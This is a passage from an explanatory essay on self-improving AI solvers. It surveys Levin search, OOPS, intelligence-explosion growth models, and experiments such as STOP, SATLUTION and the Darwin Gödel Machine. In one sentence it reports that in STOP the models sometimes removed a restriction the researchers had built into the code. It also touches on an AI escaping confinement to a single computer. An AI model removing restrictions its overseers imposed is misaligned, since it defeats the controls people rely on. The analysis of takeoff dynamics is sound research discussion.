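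The machine would then work through a training sequence, an ordered series of problems in which each solution needs only about 10 bits, or perhaps 20, beyond the earlier solutions. At 10 bits the multiplier is about a thousand, which Solomonoff thought acceptable. Ten such steps can build a 100-bit program in about 10,000 × t, while finding it in a single search would take 2^100 × t.

Solomonoff also noted that very many kinds of problem can be stated either as NP problems or as what he called "Gray NP problems", where the test returns a number to maximize. This is essentially the class jacobt called "NP-like" 33 years later. Solomonoff thought NP problems alone could supply an entire, very interesting training sequence.

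Under the plan, the machine would also improve itself. It would study its successful programs, look for regularities in how they were built, and make the useful parts more probable in later searches. Since this is also a problem of finding patterns in data, Solomonoff wanted the same machine to do it, though he would do it himself at first. jacobt's loop shares this idea but gives the solver no comparable record of what has worked.

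Solomonoff listed eight major problems with the plan. One was that he hadn't worked out which series of problems would lead the machine to discover even linear regression. This is a serious gap, because anyone who writes a sequence with steps of only 10 bits must already have a good idea of where it leads. Reusing stored routines also takes bits. Naming one of 1,000 routines takes 10 bits, so a solution that combines ten of them takes 100 bits again, unless the solver has also learned which routines tend to go together.

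### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) presented a working system of this kind, known as OOPS. It takes tasks one at a time and permanently stores the programs that solve them. For each new task, it divides its time equally between two searches. One tries extensions of the latest stored program and tests them only on the new task, since an extension can't change how that program handles the earlier tasks. The other looks for a new program that solves every task so far. New programs can call the stored ones, copy and edit them, or make some instructions more likely in the rest of the program. Apart from hardware overheads, OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same starting probabilities.

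Schmidhuber tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. But a very short program can produce it by moving the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg with the same method, then moving the largest disk, then moving the n − 1 disks onto it.

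Within a week on a personal computer, OOPS could solve the Hanoi puzzle with no more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier family of tasks, printing n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. For the first five tasks, it kept adding to a clumsy program. At n = 6, it found a new five-instruction program that calls itself, which solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. This training took roughly a third of a day. When OOPS returned to the Hanoi puzzle, it took about three more days to find a ten-instruction program that moved three disks, and the same program then solved every size up to 30.

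The first three instructions of the Hanoi program make the rest of it more likely to use instructions from the ones-and-twos program. Schmidhuber calculated that the complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, but that without this help, its essential part would have had a probability of only 4.5 × 10^−14. The ratio is about 2,000, or 11 bits. A search 2,000 times as long as those three days would have taken about 16 years.

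The experiment shows that the solution to one task can help solve another that looks unrelated. But it depended heavily on Schmidhuber, who, as he acknowledges, supplied special instructions for moving a disk and for exchanging the roles of the pegs, raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful, and chose the easier task. He also notes that OOPS doesn't invent easier tasks for itself when it faces a hard one, and that working through a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than attempting the hard one directly.

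Faster hardware wouldn't remove the need for such help. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might take a minute to find a program that has 200 new bits and runs for 10^20 steps, but that programs of this type with 300 new bits would stay out of reach for centuries.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems on a finite set of candidates. This might seem to conflict with the idea of a general-purpose search method.

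If each of four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, may be right or wrong, there are 16 possible problems. A method that tests A first succeeds at once in 8 of them. In the other 8, B, C and D are each right in 4, so it makes no difference which comes next. After testing two candidates, every method has found a right answer in 12 of the 16 problems. Finding that A is wrong provides no information about the others, so there is nothing to learn from experience.

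The usual reply is that real problems aren't spread evenly over all the possibilities. A problem with a 20-bit answer has about a million candidate answers, so there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to mark each candidate right or wrong. Checkers of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2^1,001 of these. A problem that someone can state with a short checker is therefore an extreme exception, and an average over all possible problems is almost no guide to it. Levin's search is consistent with the theorem because, when the right answers follow no pattern, the shortest successful program is usually about as long as the answer, so the search does no better than trying every candidate.

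Schmidhuber similarly replies that most pairs of possible problems have nothing in common, but that the problems people find interesting tend to be closely related, and teachers arrange them so that one solution helps with the next. He adds that nearly all of computer science concerns a few unusual sets of problems with regularities that a program can exploit.

This answers the claim that a general solver is impossible, but it doesn't show that any two particular problems, such as timetabling and factoring, are related enough that progress on one would help with the other.

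### How many problems it takes to trust a simple solver

Learning theory has a precise version of jacobt's Occam's razor argument. It works like Valiant's theorem but allows for solvers with imperfect scores. Suppose the training problems come at random from a fixed source and every score lies between 0 and 1. For a solver chosen in advance, the probability that its average score on m problems exceeds its true average by more than e is at most exp(−2me²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. As in Valiant's theorem, multiplying by the number of candidates, here at most 2^L, bounds the chance that this happens to any of them. Setting that product equal to d and solving for m gives

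m = (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2e²)

For a 10,000-bit solver (about a page of code), with e = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this requires about 347,000 training problems. With that many, there is a 95% chance that no solver of this length has a training score more than 0.1 above its true average. This holds no matter how the loop found the solver or how many candidates it tried.

With only 1,000 training problems, the same formula covers solvers of at most 24 bits, too short for any useful program. jacobt's penalty is much more lenient. If he measures length in bits, a 1,000-bit solver loses only 0.1 from its score with 1,000 problems.

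The bound is conservative, and a solver that falls outside it may still do well. Testing a single finished solver also takes far fewer problems. The L term disappears, and 150 fresh problems are enough for the same e and d. Withholding problems for testing, as jacobt suggests, therefore provides better evidence than his length penalty, provided the operators don't repeatedly use the same withheld problems to choose between versions. If they chose the best of a thousand versions this way, they would need about 500 problems.

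Like Valiant's theorem, both guarantees cover only new problems from the same source. jacobt claimed more, that a solver with a very high score would do very well on "completely new optimization problems". If the source is an equal mix of satisfiability, scheduling and proof search, the bound doesn't cover protein folding. Even within the mix, it applies only to the average, so an average shortfall of 0.1 could be 0.3 in one family and zero in the other two. Variety in the training set helps because it widens the source. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also improves performance on tasks outside the source.

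### Language models as universal solvers

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends Levin's analysis to language models. A model can work on a problem by writing out intermediate steps one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a chain of reasoning gives the probability of the whole chain, which replaces 2^−L. The paper defines the "proper time" of a solution as the length of the chain divided by its probability, and shows that a search procedure that uses the model can find the solution in about twice that many steps.

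Small differences in how well a model predicts each token greatly change its chance of finding a solution. If a solution is a chain of 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the chain has a probability of 2^−100, and the search is hopeless. At 0.9 per token, the model produces the chain about once in 38,000 attempts, and at 0.99 about once in three. Most problems have many acceptable chains, which improves the odds further.

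Their central theorem generalizes Solomonoff's argument. The base-2 logarithm of the speed-up from training equals the number of bits of information the training data share with the solution. Each useful bit halves the search time, so a hint with ten useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster.

The theory also predicts that training can go wrong if it rewards only right answers and doesn't penalize computation, because a solver can then get full marks by brute force without learning anything. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and recommend a penalty on time, which forces a solver to learn in order to be fast. jacobt's penalty on steps already does this.

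His length penalty fits less well with their analysis. They argue that a solver of checkable problems should store as much as it can from its training data, since any fact may shorten a later search and the checker will reject mistakes. jacobt penalized length to prevent this kind of storage. But a length penalty treats reusable material, such as a lemma or a routine, the same as a list of answers to the training problems. Testing on withheld problems can distinguish the two. A checker also doesn't entirely prevent overfitting, because a solver that is too slow on new problems will fail them under a time limit.

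Achille and Soatto's theory covers only tasks with a checker or a known reward. They acknowledge that most real problems also require the solver to learn from uncertain data, and sometimes to learn what counts as success.

### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues are far more pessimistic in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of situations and how people behave in them. She wants a method that uses these examples to produce a program within a given length limit that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They argue that, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such method can run in polynomial time. If one could, it would also solve the NP-hard problem of distinguishing data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short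 program does better than chance.

If this result applied to the actual learning of human-like intelligence, no search method would let a solver reach it by practising on examples. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy disputes that it applies. He argues that the proof assumes, without justification, that examples of human behaviour could follow any distribution a program can generate, including ones designed to be hard to learn. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely and take into account that each learning system favours some patterns over others.

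Guerzhoy has the stronger argument, because the theorem concerns the hardest possible data, while human behaviour is one particular source of data with a lot of regularity. But his rebuttal doesn't establish how hard human behaviour is to learn, so complexity theory doesn't settle the question either way.

### The test case: what the seed supplies

Solomonoff and Schmidhuber had to supply the vocabulary and starting probabilities that made their searches short by hand. In the test case, the language model supplies both. People have written a great deal about satisfiability, scheduling and proof, so a good new method in these areas may be only a few bits away from what the model already produces. The training set has no fixed order, but a mix of easy and hard problems can serve the same purpose, because the scorer accepts even slight gains and the first gains come from the easy problems.

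The Occam bound applies to the length added to the seed, provided the operators choose the seed before they draw the training problems and the model hasn't already seen them. A 10,000-bit change to the surrounding code again requires about 347,000 problems. Changing a million of the model's weights, at 16 bits each, would require about 555 million. Generators can easily produce that many satisfiability and scheduling problems, but interesting mathematical statements are harder to obtain. If the training problems come from generators, the guarantee would cover only the kind of problem the generators make.

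One method can therefore work on all three families, and could accept any other problem that has a checker. How well it does on a new kind of problem depends mostly on what the seed already contains. If the solution needs 20 bits that the model lacks, the search is easy, but if it needs 100 and there are no easier problems to solve along the way, the search is as hopeless as Levin's.

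## How much a solver gains by improving itself

A solver that cannot find a solution might find it after first improving how it searches. jacobt expected his loop to work this way. How far the process goes depends on how much an improvement increases the solver's abilities and how much of that increase helps it find further improvements.

### What a thousand-fold speed-up buys

Suppose a new version of a solver uses the same method as the old one but runs 1,000 times as fast. How much this helps depends on how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. The table gives the largest n the solver can handle in the time the old version took to run 10^12 steps.

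| Cost in steps | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 39 | 49 | 10 variables |
| 1.3^n | 105 | 131 | 26 variables |
| n^3 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times the size |

The first row describes trying every combination of values for n true-or-false variables. The second row uses a rate close to the best anyone has proved for the worst cases of 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three parts. In each row, a thousand-fold speed-up adds a fixed number of variables, and a second thousand-fold speed-up would add only that number again.

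A better method can help far more than a faster machine. Switching from the method in the first row to the one in the second raises the limit from 39 variables to 105. Reaching 105 with the first method would take a machine about 4 × 10^19 times as fast. But many complexity theorists expect every method for 3-SAT to take exponential time on the worst cases. If they are right, improvements could lower the 1.3, but the worst-case time would still grow exponentially.

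Chess programs have improved through both faster hardware and better software. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that each doubling of a fixed program's computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Better software raised ratings more. He puts Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, at about 2,700 points on 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 points on 2.4 billion.

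### When gains feed on themselves

The arithmetic so far treats an improvement as a single event. In a loop, the improved solver looks for the next improvement, and a simple equation describes the possible outcomes. Let S be the amount of work on better solvers that the current solver does in a day. The model is

dS/dt = S^r

where the exponent r says how strongly present capability affects the speed of further gains. If S starts at 1, and the unit of time is how long S would take to double at its initial rate, the solutions are as follows.

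| r | S at time t | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 9 | 999 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 4.3 | 61 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 | 0.999 |

When r is below 1, the solver keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and S becomes infinite at a finite time (t = 1 in the last row).

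We can take that last case seriously without believing in the infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats the infinity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier point. If the real limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, the equation could still describe most of the climb.

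The paper also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dS/dt equals S × log S, for example, S grows as an exponential of an exponential. More importantly for a loop, the paper highlights the generation time, which is how long one pass takes. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements fit into any period, so S stays finite at every moment, however large each improvement is.

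### Where the exponent comes from

*Takeoff Speed*, a post on LessWrong, derives the exponent r from the returns to research. It assumes that a system does research at a rate equal to its capability S, and that accumulated research R produces capability S = R^a. Capability then grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/a), so r = 2 − 1/a. If doubling capability takes four times the accumulated research, then a = 1/2 and r = 0, and the system improves only linearly even though it does all its own research. Any a below 1 gives an r below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. The post argues that an exponential explosion is unlikely because it requires the design of intelligence to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns.

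A commenter objected to the starting assumption that each improvement adds a fixed amount of efficiency, arguing that a clever trick often makes a program 10% more efficient, whatever its present efficiency. In that case S = 1.1^R, and r = 2. The author replied that he had not considered this and that it made strong feedback more plausible. The post quotes a similar example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI makes 40 breakthroughs a year and each one speeds it up by 10%. The first breakthrough takes about nine days, and any number of them would take no more than about 100 days in total. This assumes that breakthroughs never get harder to find.

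Economists have a model that allows for this. In the version that Forethought's paper adapts to AI, research output depends on two numbers. The first, λ, measures how well extra researchers add up. With λ = 0.7, doubling their number raises output by 62%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, making the software twice as efficient is like doubling the number of researchers, and the equation becomes the one above with

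r = 1 + λ − β

If λ = 0.7, progress accelerates when β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) and slows when β = 1 (r = 0.7). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* likewise holds computing power fixed and finds that progress accelerates only if the returns to software research exceed a threshold.

### What evidence could fix it

In principle, operators can measure r by comparing a solver's weekly gain at two values of S. Suppose it gains 0.04 a week when S is 1. If it still gains 0.04 a week when S reaches 2, r is 0. If it gains 0.08, r is 1, and if it gains 0.16, r is 2. The hardware and the amount of human help must stay the same, or the operators may mistake their own contribution for feedback.

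Whether growth looks exponential or linear also depends on the unit. Another commenter on *Takeoff Speed* pointed out that if one measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. For example, if a problem takes 2^n steps for n variables, a solver whose speed doubles every month can handle only one more variable each month. Both descriptions are correct, but r describes the loop only if S measures the work of finding improvements, because that is what goes back into the loop.

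The historical evidence is mixed. Yudkowsky observes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially over the decades, and that the power of its processors grew even faster. He also suspects that in many sciences exponentially growing effort has produced about the same progress each year. He concludes that no single law governs the returns to thinking. People did all this research, and their brains did not improve from one generation of chips to the next. The record is evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it contains no example of a researcher who became better at research by redesigning itself.

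A controlled experiment would be more direct. It would give the original improver and the improved one the same starting program and the same budget to look for the next improvement. The gains compound if the improved one does better, and merely add up if both do equally well.

Progress may also come in jumps that no smooth equation describes. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav simulated an optimizer that searches a landscape of possible optimizers and searches a wider area as it gets stronger. Sudden jumps occurred in 9 of 14 runs, including one by a factor of about 16. niplav later said he no longer much endorsed the model. Most algorithms in its landscape are fairly good, whereas in reality nearly all are useless.

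### Does complexity set a low ceiling?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has argued that self-improvement must soon run out because the interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. He reasons that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying itself. A more charitable reading is that a fixed amount of computation produces a smaller improvement at each level, but Gwern says the AI could then keep improving by using more computation.

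Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also disputes each step of the argument that hard problems will keep AI weak. Theorems about NP-hard problems concern exact answers in the worst case, while a good approximation is usually enough in practice. By 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Small advantages can also have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Evolution faced diminishing returns too. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and Gwern doubts that people are 113 times as intelligent in any absolute sense, but people still dominate the planet.

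A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI* replied that complexity is still a decent guide to what is hard, especially when measured by the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. That seems a fair correction, since Gwern shows that complexity theory doesn't prove a low ceiling but leaves open how high the ceiling is. The 2012 solver also can't use some of the ways around a ceiling, because it runs on a disconnected machine and cannot buy more hardware or choose easier problems. Gwern grants that Naam's assumption of fixed resources might fit an AI permanently confined to one computer, but doubts that such an AI could be very intelligent if it never found a way out.

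Yudkowsky frames the same dispute as a question about one number, k, which he borrows from nuclear reactors. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For a self-improving solver, it is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k is 0.5, a first gain of one unit leads to a half, then a quarter and so on, for a total of two. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, so small differences near 1 matter a great deal. In the first artificial reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down.

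The case for a low k is another form of the first row of the speed-up table. If capability grows only with the logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work yield about 20 units of capability (using base-2 logarithms), and reinvesting those 20 units adds only about 0.00003 more. Yudkowsky calls this outcome a fizzle. He argues against it from human evolution, in which the later steps towards our species did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He adds that an AI, unlike any human inventor so far, could invest its discoveries in a larger, faster or better-designed brain. He was confident that this would eventually produce an explosion. His evidence counts against logarithmic returns as a universal law, but natural selection is a very different process from a program editing its own code, so how easily it improved brains is weak evidence of how easily a program could improve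 a solver.

He was more cautious about where an explosion could start. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can be applied to its own code. The result is a faster compiler, but it makes the same optimizations as before, so a second pass gains nothing. At the other extreme, he thought that an AI as good at computer science as John von Neumann, but faster and running in many copies, would surely be enough if an explosion was possible at all. He guessed that the threshold lay somewhere in between. The self-improving systems that people have built since then also lie between those extremes.

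### Rules and proofs

Two early designs failed for opposite reasons. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, was a collection of rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite existing rules or create new ones. In 1981 and 1982 it won a national tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary warships. But Lenat worked closely with the program, discarding bad ideas and encouraging good ones, and he credited himself with about 60% of the fleet and Eurisko with 40%. Eurisko never improved steadily without him because, although it could change its rules freely, it was poor at identifying which changes were good.

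Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites a part of itself only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than continuing to search for an alternative. If its assumptions about the world are correct, every change is therefore an improvement by its own standard. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct in practice, as Schlak (2026) points out in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* Later systems dropped the proof requirement and instead tested each new version on examples, as jacobt had proposed.

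### STOP: a program that improves the program that improves programs

The published work closest to the 2012 loop is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University, Microsoft Research and OpenAI. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a scoring function and a first attempt at a solution. The improver prompts a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, for several better solutions, scores them and returns the best. The improver itself is ordinary code that sets the prompts and processes the model's replies.

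Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can serve as the first attempt in a task of its own. One round of STOP goes like this:

1. Define the score of an improver as the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of training tasks.
2. Give the current improver this scoring function and its own source code, and ask it for a better version.
3. Make whatever it returns the current improver, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

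In jacobt's terms, the improver is the solver and the average is the scorer. Unlike jacobt's printed loop, STOP lets the program read its own code. STOP also has no outer rule that a replacement must beat its predecessor, so a bad round can replace the improver with a worse one.

The training task was a puzzle about ten-bit strings. Each string has a label meant to show whether an unknown selection of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program must work out the correct labels for new strings. Average accuracy on fresh puzzles over five runs with GPT-4 rose during the first three rounds, though not in every round of every run. The rewritten improvers used standard search techniques, such as keeping several of the best solutions and developing each further, or gradually reducing random variation.

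Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five tasks not used in its development.

| Task | With the original improver | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maximum cut (dividing a network in two) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 44.3% | 56.7% |
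| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities) | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improver's skill carried over to all five problems, but very unevenly, with a gain of 54 percentage points on 3-SAT and 1.5 on quadratic assignment. The table overstates what a typical run would achieve, because the researchers selected the improver for its good performance.

All of these gains came from better use of GPT-4, whose weights never changed. A better search procedure can find more of the good solutions the model can write, but once it finds most of them, further changes to the procedure can add little. Whether the loop worked at all also depended on the strength of the model. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and average performance fell. It also fell, more gradually, with Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Yet the original improver had scored 65% with GPT-3.5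 and 61% with GPT-4, so a model that does better at a task may still be worse at improving the program that does it.

In a small fraction of their proposed improvements, the models also removed a restriction that the researchers had built into the code.

### SATLUTION: better solvers from an unchanged improver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger-scale work on the first of the test case's three families. Its system, SATLUTION, rewrites complete satisfiability solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. It began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest that gives programs 5,000 seconds per formula. One of Anthropic's Claude models planned the changes and another wrote them.

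Each new version had to compile, pass a test on easy formulas, and then get harder ones right. If it claimed that a formula was satisfiable, a checker tested its assignment, and if it claimed that the formula was unsatisfiable, another checker verified its proof. Versions that passed ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processors, and the results guided the next round of changes.

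After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on formulas from the 2025 competition. Their best solver solved 347 and the competition's winner solved 334, both on the researchers' own hardware. (The winner's official count was 327, on different machines.) The advantage is about 4%, on a problem that specialists have worked on for decades. Memorisation is unlikely to explain it, because the system had never seen these formulas.

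SATLUTION improved rapidly in its first five to ten cycles, partly because it could combine the strengths of its five starting programs. Later cycles brought smaller and smaller gains, and it took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas.

It also needed a lot of human help. The researchers wrote the programs that measured performance and an initial set of rules covering basic knowledge about satisfiability, forbidden shortcuts and mandatory tests. In an early trial of 20 cycles without these rules, seven versions failed and eight were significantly slower. The system could later add its own rules, but it did consistently worse when it had only those.

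SATLUTION is strong evidence that a language model can improve a solver by trial and error, but it provides no evidence that the gains compound. The satisfiability solver improved while the Claude models that wrote the changes stayed the same, and a faster solver doesn't make them better programmers. As with the compiler in Yudkowsky's example, the improvements don't make the system better at finding further improvements.

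### Letting the gains reach the improver

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve closes part of this gap. It uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to code, including some of the code used to train Gemini. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it made a routine for multiplying matrices 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

This is a real loop, but a weak one, because although a Gemini model helped to train its successor, the saving was small. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations, and later savings are likely to be harder to find. The gain from improving one part of a process is also limited by the parts left unchanged. The two percentages imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, 95% of the time would have remained.

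The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) feeds gains back more directly. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. The system stores every version that still works as a possible starting point, not just the latest or best, because a change that seems useless now may make a later improvement possible. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

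Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. In a test of this, similar to the controlled experiment described earlier, the original agent made all the changes. The final results were worse than when improved agents edited themselves, so at least some of the gains compounded. But as in STOP, the language model stayed fixed throughout, and 80 rounds that ended with half the tasks unsolved are too few to show whether the process was slowing down or speeding up.

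### Whether the loops compound in the laboratories

AI companies can improve everything at once, including the models, the code around them and the training methods. When Schlak's article appeared in July 2026, AI systems were already optimizing small parts of their own software, but none could produce a complete, improved copy of itself. Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80% of its code, but according to Schlak, its developers still had to check that code line by line.

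As Schlak reports, Anthropic had written a few weeks earlier that systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

The share of code that AI writes does not measure the rate of progress, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose AI did a quarter of all research work instantly, and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go 1.33 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go 10 times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come at the end, when few tasks still need people. These speedups do not measure r, which depends on whether a faster laboratory finds improvements faster than they get harder to find. To estimate r, outsiders would need figures on research effort and the resulting gains over several generations of models, with the growth in computing power separated out.

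Researchers disagree about how close AI is to a complete self-improvement loop. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that the real gap is verification. People still choose which part of the code to improve, and an AI that can't tell whether its work is good may stall after the first round. Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks the remaining obstacles have known solutions that only need refining. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build one.

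Yang's objection applies least to the kind of solver that jacobt proposed, because its problems all come with checkers, which SATLUTION relied on to make progress. The objection is stronger against a loop meant to improve general ability, because much of what makes a language model better is hard to check.

### The test case: what the loop would keep

The 2012 loop would very probably improve at first if its seed were a language model. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine show that a capable model can improve the code around it, and SATLUTION shows that one can improve on expert solvers for the first of the three families. It is less clear how long the gains would last, and several features of the design make runaway improvement less likely.

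The score cannot exceed 1. At jacobt's example rate, a right answer after 250,000 steps earns 0.75. A solver that needs a thousandth of the steps earns 0.99975, so later improvements can add at most 0.00025 on that problem. For the solver to keep gaining much from improving itself, the operators would have to supply harder problems. If the steps needed grow exponentially with the number of variables, each large gain in efficiency lets the solver handle only a few more variables.

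Each round of the loop also takes a minimum amount of time, because the scorer has to run each new solver on the training problems, however quickly that solver was found. By Forethought's argument, this rules out infinite growth in a finite time but allows very large gains.

The penalty on steps could also cause the loop to lose its ability to improve itself. A language model whose weights fill ten gigabytes performs roughly 10^10 operations for every word or part of a word it writes. The operators would have to set a far smaller penalty per step than in jacobt's example to let the model run at all. Even then, a specialised satisfiability program would use far fewer steps on most formulas, so the loop would favour versions that call the model only when it raises the score, perhaps for difficult proofs. The scorer rates a version only on the training problems, not on its successors, so it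 would not reward keeping the code that uses the model to write better solvers. A version that dropped this code could score higher by using fewer steps, become the current solver and then be unable to find a replacement, however often the loop doubled its budget.

STOP avoids this because it scores a program on how well it improves other solutions, which is the skill self-improvement needs. The operators of the test case could do something similar by adding "improve this solver" to the training problems. Without that change, the loop may well produce a solver that is excellent at three kinds of problem but worse than its seed at improving itself.

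## Whether skill at checkable problems spreads to other tasks

A solver that is excellent at satisfiability, scheduling and proof search is still a narrow tool unless practice on these problems also makes it better at other tasks. The Occam bound covers only new problems from the same source, so it can't be used to predict whether this happens. The improver that STOP produced helped on five problems outside its training, but all five had checkers, and the language model's weights never changed. Better evidence comes from experiments that train a model's weights on checkable problems and then test the model on other tasks.

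### How a checker trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It starts with an existing language model, and one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, each with its working. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The working earns nothing by itself.
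3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), it computes advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the words of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the words of the rest become less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore depends on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

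Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual training recipe in *Native Reasoning Models*. A model first imitates worked solutions and then goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They point out that RLVR needs a checker, which confines it to areas such as mathematics and programming.

RLVR experiments are the best available guide to what practice on checkable problems does to a language model. Their rewards come from the same kind of checker as in the 2012 loop, and the test case allows a new version to change the weights, as RLVR does. RLVR differs from the loop in that a fixed training program makes those changes, and the model never writes its own replacement.

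### Ten NP-hard problems

The most direct test trained a model on ten NP-hard problems and nothing else. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-ENGINE*, reported it in October 2025. In May 2026 Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, largely the same team, repeated the headline result and added several comparisons, so the two papers count as one experiment. The problems fall into five groups:

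- graphs: find the largest set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, find the largest set with no links between them, and colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no linked pair matches;
- scheduling: fit meetings to rooms and hours so that as many people as possible attend;
- partition: divide a network into two equal halves while cutting as little weight of links as possible;
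- selection: find the largest subset of a list that adds up to a target, cover a set with as few of the given subsets as possible, and pack the most valuable load within a weight limit;
- planning: find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and the longest loop through a network that visits no point twice.

An ordinary program generates the problems, a second one checks the answers, and a third quickly finds a good solution to serve as a yardstick. The quality of a valid answer is its value divided by the yardstick's value, or the reverse when smaller is better. The reward is then

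reward = format + result

where format is +1 if the answer has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't, and result is the quality if the answer obeys the problem's rules and −1.5 if it doesn't. A correctly laid-out load worth 80, where the yardstick found one worth 100, earns 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. An overweight load in the right layout earns −0.5.

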